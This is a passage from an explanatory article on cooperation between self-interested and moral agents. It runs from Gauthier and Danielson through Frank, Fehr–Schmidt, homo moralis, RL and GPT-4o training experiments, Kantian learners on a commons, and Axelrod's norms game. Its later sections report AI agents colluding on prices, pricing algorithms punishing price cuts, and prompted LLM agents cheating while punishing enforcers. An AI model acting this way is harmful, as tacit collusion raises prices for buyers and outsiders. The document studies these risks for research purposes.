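| **Unconditional cooperator earns** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Unconditional defector earns** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
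| **Conditional cooperator earns** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator earns** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The reciprocal cooperator never earns less than the conditional cooperator, and it earns an extra point from every unconditional cooperator. If a constrained maximiser accepts constraint only because doing so earns it more, it seems to have no reason to pass up that point. Gauthier objected that an agent like the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster", and Danielson responded in a chapter called "A Moral Monster?"

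According to Philipps, he defended this by arguing that conditional cooperators unintentionally help exploiters, because they support unconditional cooperators, whom straightforward maximisers exploit. The payoffs in the table support this. In a population of conditional and unconditional cooperators, everyone earns 2 points, so nothing stops the unconditional ones from becoming more common. Once they make up more than half, a defector joining the population earns more than anyone else. This can't happen among reciprocal cooperators, because unconditional cooperators earn less than everyone else and disappear, and a defector always earns less than the reciprocal cooperators.

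Philipps compares the policy to that of a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. He thinks that once real people take the place of the rabbits, the attempt to derive morality from rationality has plainly failed. The policy also lowers the players' combined payoff. When a reciprocal cooperator exploits an unconditional one, they earn 3 points between them, whereas a conditional cooperator and an unconditional one earn 4.

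He also doubts that the reciprocal cooperator is the more rational of the two. When two reciprocal cooperators meet, neither can safely commit itself first, because the other would then exploit it. Philipps suggests a default rule for such cases: agents that follow the same rule and can't otherwise decide should cooperate. Danielson had proposed a narrower rule of this kind, and the program he wrote did cooperate with copies of itself. But bargaining with everyone is slow. Philipps cites Max Weber's observation that American department stores did well partly because customers could rely on fixed prices instead of haggling.

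There may be no final winner, because a new rule can always respond to the existing ones. Philipps counts 2 ways to act without considering the partner, 4 rules that respond to the partner's action, 16 that respond to the partner's rule and 65,536 at the next level. One agent at that level might act as a conditional cooperator but defect against reciprocal cooperators. In a population without unconditional defectors, reciprocal cooperators would earn more than these agents only while these agents were a minority.

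According to an encyclopedia entry also called *Artificial Morality*, early researchers, including Danielson, expected ethics to solve a problem considered impossible in game theory, cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Ken Binmore and Brian Skyrms expected less in their later work. Strictly speaking, Danielson's programs played a different game. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, nothing about one player can affect the other's choice, but here each program's design affected how its partner treated it. This is not a defect if real agents can read each other, but the result depends entirely on whether they can.

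### Having a disposition and acting on it

After the first harvest, the farmer who received help still has to decide whether to give any. Being someone who repays favours has already brought the benefit, and repaying this one would take a day's work and bring nothing more. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh summarises Gauthier as arguing that it is rational to acquire this disposition, because it brings the highest payoff attainable in practice with similar agents, and that once an agent has it, it is rational to act on it.

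The second step doesn't follow from the first. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a well-known counterexample. A robber threatens a man's children to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer affect him and the robber has no reason to carry them out. Taking the drug was sensible, but that doesn't make everything he does under its influence sensible. Similarly, a disposition to repay can be worth having even though each repayment is a loss.

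Gauthier can reply that an agent which judges every act by its payoff will end up with less payoff, because nobody will help it. That is true, but it shows that the agent would do better with a disposition to repay cooperation. If the agent can drop this disposition once its partner has cooperated, a payoff maximiser will do so, and a partner that knows this won't cooperate. If the agent can't drop it, the partner is safe, but the agent cooperates because of how it is built, not because cooperating is the best choice at that moment. The disposition might also change what the agent wants, so that betraying a cooperator lowers its utility. Repaying cooperation is then rational by the agent's new standard, but the agent is no longer a payoff maximiser. It has become more like *homo moralis*, an agent with a moral term in its objective, which the next section describes.

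A designer only needs the disposition to benefit the agent that has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds conditional strategies more convincing as a way to design agents than as moves a player makes, and suggests that transparent agents may do better with irrevocable "action protocols" than with intentions they can revise. A developer can install such a protocol so that the program follows it whether or not each act is worthwhile in itself.

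It is difficult to make the commitment irrevocable. A short program with no other instructions will carry out the protocol, but a language model that has been told to maximise its points and reasons afresh about each decision could conclude that it should abandon the protocol. The developer or user may also be tempted to replace the agent after the partner has done its part, so a commitment that binds the program but not its owner may give the partner little assurance.

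### Emotions as commitments

People have no developer to bind them. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions do this instead. In one of his examples, somebody wants to steal a man's $200 briefcase, and going to court to get it back would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings. A thief can safely take the briefcase if the owner is known to care only about money, but will probably leave it alone if the owner is known to get angry and go to court anyway, in which case the owner never has to lose the $300.

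Guilt supports cooperation in a similar way. Two people who start a restaurant together can each cheat without the other noticing, for example by taking secret payments from suppliers. Someone who would feel bad about cheating has a reason not to do it even when they can't be caught, which makes them a better partner. For this to work, the person must find it hard to act against the emotion. Frank thought guilt also helps people resist temptation when honesty would benefit them in the long run, because they feel guilt immediately while the benefits of a good reputation come later.

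Gratitude gives one answer to the problem of the second farmer, because a grateful farmer repays the help without first working out whether it is worth a day's labour. There is also evidence that people act on such feelings even when doing so is irrational in terms of payoff. The encyclopedia entry on artificial morality reports experiments in which most people carried out threats to punish unfairness.

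The other half of Frank's theory is that emotions are hard to fake. People have only limited control over their facial muscles, voice and blushing, so these give some evidence of what they feel. Frank tested this with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan by having strangers talk for about half an hour before playing a prisoner's dilemma once. The participants did better than chance at predicting who would cooperate and who would defect. That supports Frank's claim that people are somewhat translucent, but Gauthier's formula requires partners to recognise cooperators at least twice as often as defectors fool them, and considerably more often where cooperators are scarce.

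Emotional commitment can also hurt the group. Philipps illustrates the game of Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst result for both players, with two farmers who live behind a dike that will break in the next storm unless somebody reinforces it. If one farmer is visibly too stubborn to help, the other's best response is to do all the work. A player thus gains by binding himself to defect, as long as the other hasn't done the same. Philipps finds that the successful strategy in Chicken is that of a bully, who is tough with soft opponents but gives way to tough ones. Anger can support a commitment to cooperate or to defect, so an agent that can bind itself won't necessarily cooperate.

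### Mimics

All these arguments are weakened if a straightforward maximiser can pass for a constrained one. In Gauthier's formula, mimicry raises q, and even in the best case p has to be more than twice q. If mimics fool constrained maximisers half as often as constrained maximisers recognise each other, constraint brings no advantage in any population. Selection also favours mimicry, because an agent that shows the signs of a cooperator and then defects receives help without giving any. Biologists call this the green-beard problem. A gene that gave its carriers a green beard and made them help others with green beards would lose out to one that gave them only the beard.

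Frank answered that some signs are hard to copy. A large toad has a deep croak because of its size, and a small toad can't easily produce one. He thought facial expressions were also hard to copy because they were connected to emotions before anyone used them as signals, so mimics would have had to break an existing connection.

He also accepted that there would be some mimics, and worked out how many. His game has payoffs of $6, $4, $2 and $0, which is Gauthier's game multiplied by six. Suppose cooperators and defectors look alike at first, but a cooperator can pay $1 to tell them apart. A cooperator that checks can find another cooperator and net $3. A cooperator that doesn't check gets $4 from a cooperator and nothing from a defector, so it expects $4 times the share of cooperators. Checking is worthwhile only if that share is below 75%.

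When cooperators make up less than 75% of the population, they check and earn $3 while defectors are left with each other and earn $2, so cooperators spread. Above 75%, nobody bothers to check, and defectors earn more and spread. The population settles at three cooperators to every defector. On this account, mimicry leaves a permanent minority of cheats but doesn't destroy cooperation. The result assumes that the $1 check always works. If mimics can pass it too, cooperators can't use it to avoid pairing with defectors.

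Artificial agents lack the physical connection that Frank relied on. An agent without an anger variable can announce that it is angry as easily as an agent with one. Simulated emotions may still be useful as decision rules (discussed in a later section), but they are much weaker evidence of how an agent will behave than a human face is, unless somebody can check what produces them.

### Readable code

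Code seems to offer such a check. The simplest program that uses it cooperates if its partner's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A mimic can't pass this test, since any program with the same code would also cooperate. But the test is far too strict. Two conditional cooperators from different developers would defect against each other, and so would two copies of the same program if one had an added comment.

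A more flexible program can run its partner's code to see what the partner will do. But if the partner is also running the first program's code, neither ever moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worse pairing, in which one program is written to copy its partner's move and the other to do the opposite, so no pair of moves satisfies both. Danielson's versions of the conditional and reciprocal cooperators avoided the loop when paired with programs of the same type, though his conditional cooperator could still get stuck with some other programs.

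Chance can also break the loop. Suppose a program cooperates outright 1% of the time, and otherwise runs its partner's code against itself and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on, until one of them happens to cooperate outright. Every program in the chain then copies that move, so both cooperate. If the partner always defects, the program cooperates only 1% of the time. Programs can also look for a mathematical proof that their partner will cooperate. Andrew Critch has shown that two such programs can cooperate without having to run each other.

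These methods work for short, unchanging programs, which are much easier to recognise than people. But an agent's owner can show one program and run another, or change the program after the inspection. Preventing this requires trusted hardware or a trusted third party, and agents that have either could often use a mediator or a contract instead.

Language models also cannot be read the way Danielson's programs could. A model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably work out from them how it will treat a given partner. Its behaviour also depends on instructions that the owner may keep private. Two agents that run on the same model have a good deal of information about each other, but one may have been told to cooperate and the other to take whatever it can get.

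Readability can help exploiters too. It lets the reciprocal cooperator find unconditional cooperators and take advantage of them. An exploiter that has a copy of another agent can try thousands of approaches on it in private until one succeeds, which nobody can do to a person. In Gauthier's terms, access to the code may raise p, but it can also raise q.

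## Putting moral norms into an agent's objective

A payoff maximiser that binds itself to cooperate would still prefer to defect, so its partner has to trust that the commitment will hold. A designer can avoid this problem by changing what the agent maximises, as in the first section, where the agent was penalised for exploiting a cooperator. The agent then follows the norm because breaking it would lower its utility.

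The size of that penalty suited one set of payoffs. Economists have worked out formulas that apply a norm to any game, and researchers have since used these and similar formulas to train learning agents and language models.

### Guilt and envy

Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed the best-known formula in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, to explain why people share in some experiments and compete ruthlessly in others. They assumed that some people dislike unequal payoffs, a preference known as inequity aversion. If a player receives x and its partner receives y, the player's utility is

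x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The weight α measures how much the player minds being behind (envy), and β how much it minds being ahead (guilt). Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β, because people usually mind being behind more. They also kept β below 1, since a player with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce its lead by a dollar.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that exploits a cooperator is 5 points ahead, so its utility is 5 − 5β. Mutual cooperation gives it 3, so cooperation is the best reply to cooperation once β reaches 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating gives −5α and defecting gives 1, so defection remains the best reply whatever the weights. Like the earlier penalty, guilt turns the dilemma into a Stag Hunt, which is a coordination problem.

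Envy makes the coordination harder, because an exploited player suffers from being behind as well as from getting nothing. If α and β are both 0.5, an agent should cooperate only if it puts the chance of its partner cooperating at 87.5% or more. Without envy, the figure falls to 67%. A designer could leave out this human trait, but envy can lead an agent to punish free-riders at its own expense. For example, a player that is behind and has an α of 1 will give up one point to take two or more away from the player ahead.

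In larger groups, the formula averages the differences between the player and each of the others. In the four-player public goods game from the first section, a player who free-rides when the other three contribute gains 5 units and ends up 10 units ahead of each of them. Contributing is therefore the best reply to three contributors if β is at least 0.5.

One selfish player is enough to end cooperation, as Fehr and Schmidt pointed out. If it contributes nothing, the other three have 15 each and it has 25. A contributor that also stops would have 20, which is 10 more than the two remaining contributors. Continuing is worthwhile only if 2β − α is at least 1.5, which is impossible because β is below 1 and α is at least as large as β. Everyone therefore stops contributing, however much three of the four care about equality. Leaving out envy (setting α to 0) helps only a little, because a player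 with a β of 0.75 would then keep contributing alongside one free-rider, but no permitted β is high enough for it to continue alongside two.

### What if everyone did the same?

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, studied a moral term that doesn't compare payoffs at all. If a player uses strategy x and its partner uses y, write π(x, y) for the player's payoff. The utility of *homo moralis* is

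(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

The first part is the payoff the player actually gets, and the second is the payoff it would get if its partner used the same strategy. This is a version of Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everybody to follow, so economists call this reasoning Kantian. The moral weight κ runs from 0 for a payoff maximiser to 1 for an agent that considers only what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

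The formula also applies to groups. In the four-player public goods game, contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 5 units, but each player would be 10 units better off if everybody contributed than if nobody did. Contributing is therefore the better choice if 10κ > 5(1 − κ), or κ > 1/3. Neither number depends on what the others actually do, so one selfish player can't make the rest stop contributing.

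In the prisoner's dilemma, *homo moralis* with moral weight κ gets 3 from cooperating with a cooperator and 5(1 − κ) + κ from exploiting one, so it cooperates if κ is at least 1/2. Against a defector, it gets 3κ from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates if κ is at least 1/3. It therefore has neither greed nor fear when κ is at least 1/2. The table compares the weights each design needs.

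| | To cooperate with a cooperator | To cooperate with a defector | To contribute in a group of 4 | To contribute in a group of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guilt (β)** | 0.4 | No weight is enough | 0.5, if all others contribute | 0.9, if all others contribute |
| ***Homo moralis* (κ)** | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

In large groups, a contributor gets back little of what it gives, so guilt has to be very strong to make it contribute. The moral weight that *homo moralis* needs rises much more slowly with group size, and it never goes above 1/2 when the pool is doubled.

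The formula can also produce strange behaviour. An agent with a κ of 0.4 cooperates with defectors but defects against cooperators, because defection gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. The thresholds change if agents can choose at random. Alger and Weibull's result for the prisoner's dilemma implies that two *homo moralis* agents playing each other always defect if κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperate if it is at least 2/3. Between those values they cooperate some of the time, and at 1/2 they do so two-thirds of the time.

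Kantian reasoning is different from kindness. Alger and Weibull give an example, suggested by Ariel Rubinstein, that can be pictured as two agents meeting in a narrow passage. If one pushes ahead and the other gives way, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both push or both give way, they get nothing. If all the locals push, a selfish visitor gives way, because 1 is better than 0, and so does an altruist. A fully Kantian visitor tosses a coin, because that is the best strategy for two agents that use the same one. The Kantian therefore pushes half the time, which leaves the locals worse off than if they had met the selfish visitor.

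### Which moral weights survive

Alger and Weibull mainly asked which preferences would last if those that brought higher payoffs spread. They assumed that agents can't see each other's preferences, so a moral agent can't win its partner's cooperation by being recognised as one, the way Gauthier's constrained maximiser does.

Suppose that nearly everyone uses strategy x and a few newcomers use y. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and otherwise meets a resident, so its average payoff is

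(1 − σ) × π(y, x) + σ × π(y, y).

This is the utility function of *homo moralis* with κ equal to σ. If the residents have that moral weight, they already use a strategy that maximises this expression, so newcomers can't earn more by using a different one. Alger and Weibull proved that, under some technical conditions, this degree of morality is stable and preferences that lead to other behaviour are not.

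The result depends on agents tending to meet others who share their values. If partners meet at random, σ is 0 and selfishness is stable. Between siblings who inherit their values from their parents, σ is 1/2. Alger and Weibull also imagine business students in classes of 100. A new ethics course influences 40 members of one class, and half of all business partnerships form between classmates, so σ is about 0.2. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent with a moral weight of 0.2 still defects.

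If people can see which group others belong to, the stable preferences include some morality towards their own group but none towards outsiders. For artificial agents, the assumption that agents tend to meet others like themselves may hold inside a company whose agents mostly deal with one another, but much less so in an open market.

In *How norms shape the evolution of prosocial behavior*, Mintz and Fu (2024) found that moral preferences could spread even when partners met at random. Players could see and respond to each other's strategies, but could not see each other's values. Concern for the partner's payoff and a Kantian term each led to cooperation in a wide range of prisoner's dilemmas. Neither a preference for matching the partner's strategy nor a preference for equal payoffs did so on its own.

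In Mintz and Fu's model of concern for the partner, moderately concerned players cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, which protects the most generous players. But this happens only if defecting gains a player more against a defector than against a cooperator. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it gains less, so moderately concerned players defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors. Mintz and Fu exclude such games, so their finding supports moral agents in general less strongly than it first appears to.

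### Learning from moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) ran an early test of moral objectives in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Pairs of simple programs played 10,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the researchers repeated every pairing 100 times. Each program's input was both players' moves in the previous round, and it learned by trial and error which move brought it the most reward. The selfish learner's reward was its own payoff, while the others received a moral reward instead.

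| Learner | Reward in each round | Against its own type | Against the selfish learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Its own payoff | Both defect | Both defect |
| **Utilitarian** | Both players' payoffs added together | Both cooperate | Exploited |
| **Rule-based** | −5 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 | Both cooperate | Exploited |
| **Kindness** | 5 for cooperating | Both cooperate | Exploited |
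| **Equality** | Up to 1, the more equal the payoffs | Both defect in half the runs | Both defect |
| **Half kindness, half equality** | The average of the two, on the same scale | Both cooperate | Exploited |

The four cooperative types also cooperated with each other in every run. The selfish learner ended up exploiting all four in every run because of how their rewards were defined. When the partner defects, a utilitarian learner that cooperates raises the total payoff from 4 to 5, although only the partner benefits. The rule-based learner loses reward for betraying a cooperator but gains nothing by retaliating against a defector.

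The equality learner avoided being exploited because exploitation produces an unequal outcome. But it cooperated less reliably, since mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation, and it exploited the cooperative types in 15% to 20% of runs. With longer training it slowly moved towards cooperation. Combining equality and kindness with the same weight gave no protection against exploitation, and only a very high weight on equality changed the learner's behaviour.

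These results make moral agents look either gullible or unreliable, partly because the rewards apply to single moves. A designer can apply the Kantian test to whole strategies instead. Two tit-for-tat players earn as much together as two unconditional cooperators, so the moral part of the *homo moralis* formula rates the two strategies equally. Tit-for-tat earns more than unconditional cooperation against a constant defector, so a *homo moralis* agent that suspects it may meet one will prefer tit-for-tat, as long as it gives some weight to its own payoff.

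### Training a language model on the formula

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one to behave like *homo economicus*, a payoff maximiser, and the other like *homo moralis* with a κ of 0.5. Each version learned from 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The examples set out the calculation step by step and ended with the choice that maximised the utility of the type being trained.

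A strategy in this game specifies an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. If both players would open with cooperation and return it, their reply to defection is never used, so the Kantian term does not affect that reply. The agent then gets a higher payoff for itself by defecting against a defector. The formula can therefore produce a conditional cooperator without an explicit rule about retaliation.

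Lu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of payoffs, with 50 runs of each, and compared them with people from an earlier experiment. The table shows how often each cooperated.

| | Moving first | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| **Untrained GPT-4o** | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| **Trained to be selfish** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Trained to be moral** | 98% | 89% | 6% |

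The moral version behaved much as the formula predicts and mostly avoided being exploited when it moved second. It also took the payoffs into account, returning cooperation only 32% of the time when exploiting a cooperator yielded twice as much as mutual cooperation. The original GPT-4o cooperated at nearly the same rate whatever the payoffs were, so it seems to have cooperated largely out of habit.

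The training did not fully instil either objective. The selfish version always opened with cooperation, although defecting had a higher payoff given how it expected others to reply. Lu and colleagues suspect that their choice of training examples caused this. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. When accepting an unequal offer was worth 15 points and rejecting it 10, the selfish version rejected it every time. The moral version accepted only 49% of unequal offers overall, even though Lu and colleagues describe a Kantian agent as one that accepts any offer.

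They also estimated the weights that best fitted each model's choices. The moral version had a κ of 0.41, fairly close to its target of 0.5, while the selfish version had 0.17 instead of 0. Both versions behaved as if they felt guilt about being ahead, and the original model did so even more, although neither training formula included a term for guilt.

Still, training changed the model much more than instructions did. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to be selfish or moral, it cooperated at high rates either way. By contrast, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in these games, except by accepting offers. Because models start from such different behaviour, a designer can't assume that the same moral training will have the same effect on all of them.

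### Kantian agents on a commons

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) builds the Kantian idea into how an agent learns. The agents don't know the rules of the game. After each move, an agent finds out its own reward and whether everyone chose the same action. It learns only from the rounds in which they did, so it compares the rewards it gets when everyone takes one action with those it gets when everyone takes another.

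In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these agents learned always to cooperate, while ordinary selfish learners learned always to defect. Bharadwaj and colleagues then tested up to 200 agents on a simulated fishery adapted from GovSim, a set of tests for language models. In GovSim, prompting the models to consider what would happen if everyone did the same also helped. The fishery's lake holds 20 tonnes of fish per agent, and whatever the agents leave doubles each month up to that limit, so the best common policy is to take half.

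The Kantian agents learned to do that. Each caught 10 tonnes a month, or 120 in a year. Selfish learners asked for more than 45 tonnes each, emptied the lake in the first month and caught an average of 20 tonnes each. In the best setting, a group of five agents rewarded for the team's average catch did nearly as well as the Kantian agents, averaging 113 tonnes each, but shared the fish unequally. With 200 agents, learners given the team reward could not preserve the lake.

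Before training, however, the Kantian agents had to agree on a common source of random numbers so that they would all try the same action at the same time. Without this, five agents had about a one-in-a-million chance each month of all trying a catch that none of them currently favoured. They hardly learned anything, and the lake collapsed after about five months on average. This seriously limits the method for agents from different developers, which would have to agree on a source of random numbers as well as a moral principle.

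Kantian learners are also easy to exploit. A Kantian learner gets no information from rounds in which it cooperates and its partner defects, because their actions differ. If it has already learned to cooperate, it will keep cooperating with a partner that always defects. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest testing whether the other agents are Kantian and switching to a selfish best reply if they aren't, but that would bring back the recognition problem from the previous section.

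A prompt can instead instruct a language model to follow the Kantian principle. In *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, Samoylenko compared models told to reason this way with models told to maximise their payoff, in a game about shared computing resources. The models could reproduce Kantian reasoning to some extent, but the results depended on how the prompt described that reasoning, and weaker models sometimes appeared to do better than stronger ones.

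### Choosing the weights and the rule

How much weight an agent's objective should give a moral norm depends on the game. A guilt weight of 0.6 is enough to secure cooperation in the public goods game with four players but not with 20. Raising the weight secures cooperation in more situations, but it also makes the agent accept larger losses to others. The developer may choose the weight while the user bears the loss, so users have a reason to prefer a more selfish agent.

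Designers of payoff maximisers also choose a moral weight, since building such an agent amounts to setting that weight at zero. They also have to decide how much future payoffs count, which determined whether the energy reserve in the first section was sustained or depleted. But it is easier to explain to a user why an agent seeks the highest payoff for them than why it gives exactly 40% weight to a hypothetical world in which everyone acts alike.

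For Kantian agents, "the same action" is also ambiguous when their situations differ. Suppose that one agent has 100 units and another has 20, and each contributes 10 to a common pool. If everyone contributed 10% more, each would give 1 extra unit. If everyone kept 10% less, the richer agent would give 9 extra units and the poorer one only 1. Both rules treat everyone alike, but they divide the extra contributions differently. *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (2026) shows that, with a suitable way of describing the actions, Kantian reasoning can lead to any efficient division of the gains. The principle therefore doesn't determine what is fair between unequal agents, so the designer has to decide that.

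### Cooperation that harms outsiders

The prisoners in the original dilemma cooperate by keeping silent, which is good for them and bad for the prosecutor. Two competing sellers are in a similar position. They earn more if both keep their prices high, but each can gain customers by undercutting the other. If they cooperate, their customers pay higher prices, and competition law treats this as collusion.

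Lu and colleagues tested their models in such a market, with two sellers who each had a unit cost of 1 and set prices in each of 300 rounds. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its own price, was 1.47. A monopolist would have charged 1.93. They used two prompts, one emphasising long-run profit and the other noting that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives the average price in the last 20 rounds.

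| | Prompt about long-run profit | Prompt about undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| **Two untrained GPT-4o agents** | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| **Two selfish agents** | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| **Two moral agents** | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The original GPT-4o, which was so cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, colluded the most. Under the prompt about long-run profit, its prices rose about 80% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, while the moral agents' prices rose less than 40% of the way. When a moral agent faced a selfish one under the same prompt, the moral agent kept its price at around 1.68, and the selfish agent charged slightly less and earned more. The experiment had only about three runs for each combination.

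Lu and colleagues suggest that agents with explicit preferences could reduce the risk of collusion, and they regard the moral agents' low prices as consistent with Kantian reasoning. But if "everyone" in the formula means the two sellers, the best price for everyone to charge is the monopoly price. With a κ of 0.5, the formula gives a price of about 1.71 in this market under either prompt, which is more than halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The moral agents charged less than this under both prompts, so their training changed their prices for some reason other than the formula. A model that followed the formula more closely would probably have charged buyers more.

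Inequity aversion has the same gap, because it compares a player's payoff only with those of the other players. So does the utilitarian reward used by Tennant and colleagues, which would include the sellers' profits but leave out the buyers. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), a Centre for Human Progress research project on what agents can learn from human societies, warns that agents able to bargain with each other could also form cartels. The project plans to judge the norms that agents settle on against explicit standards of fairness, because a lasting norm can still be bad.

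A designer could instead include the buyers' losses in the selling agents' objective. Weighting those losses heavily enough would remove the reason to collude, but each agent would need to know what the buyers would have been willing to pay, and would be working partly against the business that deployed it. Keeping the selling agents selfish and preventing them from coordinating may be simpler, although the selfish pair in this experiment also charged well above the competitive price when the prompt stressed long-run profit.

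## Norms that a group of agents follows and enforces

A developer can write a norm into the objectives of its own agents, but not those of other developers' agents. A group can still uphold a norm among agents of any design if its members expect certain behaviour from each other and penalise those who don't behave that way. These penalties, and any rewards for good conduct, are called sanctions.

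In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) count shared behaviour as a norm only if the members' reactions to each other keep it going and similar groups could have settled on something else. In a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, for example, nearly everyone in a village shared the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. Their counterexample is animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the same water source, because they go there for the water and not because the others would react if they stayed away.

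A norm in this sense can be harmful. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. The prices the algorithms settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

### Axelrod's norms game

*An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (Axelrod, 1986) uses a computer simulation to study whether a group can maintain a norm without a central authority. In each round, each of 20 agents gets one chance to defect. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 loses 1. Before deciding, the agent learns the probability that each of the others would see the defection, which the program draws at random between 0 and 1. An agent that sees a defection can punish the defector, who then loses 9 points while the punisher loses 2.

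Each agent's strategy consists of two numbers, boldness and vengefulness. An agent defects if its boldness is higher than the chance of being seen, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. After four rounds, agents that scored well above average leave two copies of themselves, those well below average leave none, and the rest leave one. A few random changes introduce new strategies.

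A little vengefulness is enough to make defection unprofitable. If each of the other 19 agents has a 50% chance of seeing a defection and punishes only one in twenty of those it sees, the defector still loses 4.3 points on average (19 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 9), more than the 3 it gains.

But only the punisher gives up points to punish. If a punishment prevents one later defection, the punisher saves 1 point, less than the 2 it gave up, while 18 other agents save 1 point each without giving up any. Punishment is therefore also a public good, and each agent does best if the others provide it, which is known as a second-order dilemma. In Axelrod's model, the punisher doesn't save the 1 point, because agents keep the same strategy for all four rounds. Its punishment only lowers the defector's score, so that fewer bold agents appear in the next generation.

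Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations, got three quite different outcomes, and concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, almost all of which ended with bold agents and hardly any punishment.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

Axelrod's proposed solution was a metanorm, a norm of enforcing the norm. Agents could now also punish anyone they saw ignoring a defection, again losing 2 points themselves while the target lost 9. Axelrod had vengefulness govern both kinds of punishment, so an agent that let non-punishers off also let defectors off, and others could punish it for that. Without this link, punishing non-punishers would seem to need a further norm to enforce it, since it also loses the punisher points, and that norm would need another,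 without end.

With the metanorm, the norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs. Galan and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations, but in longer runs the norm usually collapsed. Their explanation is that once the norm is established, the few remaining defections are ones that were very unlikely to be seen. An agent that does see one and doesn't punish it is just as unlikely to be caught, and it avoids the 2-point loss from punishing. Vengefulness therefore declines, and eventually bold agents score better again.

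The metanorm's early success also depended on extreme penalties. An agent could gain at most 3 points a round by defecting, but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the metanorm's costs and penalties by ten, arguing that people rarely resent someone who ignores an offence as much as the offender, the norm collapsed quickly. Raising the gain from defecting from 3 to 10 points made the norm hold in almost all runs, because defections were then common enough that agents who ignored them got caught.

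A metanorm also reinforces whatever the group happens to enforce. Anagnou and Salge report that Horiguchi and colleagues ran a version of Axelrod's game with language models and prompted some of them to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, these agents cheated almost universally and punished those who punished cheating.

A designer could instead give agents a motive to punish that doesn't depend on the payoff, such as anger (see the next section). Language models may not choose to punish each other if they write the rules themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and designed rules for their own group in 30 runs, and never proposed that members give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. When they proposed penalties, they wanted an overseer or the simulation to impose them.

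### A regulator that sets limits and fines

Cheang, José and Sichman argue in *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency* that enforcement by the members themselves works only if most of them are public-spirited or if they can do each other real harm. A system open to anyone's agents may meet neither condition, so they add a regulator to oversee the agents. They call the result a norm-enhanced Markov game. In a Markov game, the players' actions change the state of a shared environment.

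Five players take turns consuming up to 1,500 units of a common resource, which regrows after all five have had a turn. It regrows fastest, by 3,750 units, when the stock is at 25,000. If everyone takes the maximum, a stock of 20,000 runs out in the fourth round.

The regulator acts once per period, which in the standard version lasts 100 turns. It observes how much of the resource is left and how regrowth has compared with consumption, recently and over a longer time. It can then raise or lower the limit on what a player may consume in a turn and a multiplier that scales the fine for exceeding that limit. Its reward is the total the players consume during the period, so it does well if they consume a lot without running the resource down.

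The players see the stock, the limit and the fine multiplier. Each is selfish and learns by trial and error how much to consume, based on what it gains from consumption and loses in fines. The players need no built-in norm and don't have to punish each other. The regulator learns at the same time from the effects of its own rules.

In an earlier study, Cheang and colleagues found that players with a regulator learned to keep to the limit and preserve the resource. The new experiments tested how often the regulator should act and how harsh the fines should be, with ten runs of each version. A regulator that acted every 50 turns achieved the highest total consumption, around 600,000 units per game, but this later fell by about a third, perhaps because the training was unstable. Keeping the stock at its best level for the whole game would yield about 750,000 units. A regulator that acted only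 every 500 turns always did far worse than the more active ones, because the resource could run out before it responded.

Fixed fine multipliers of 2 and 3 led to higher consumption than multipliers of 0.5 and 1. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier was not noticeably better than fixing it. Cheang and colleagues did not test harsher fines, so the best multiplier may be above 3.

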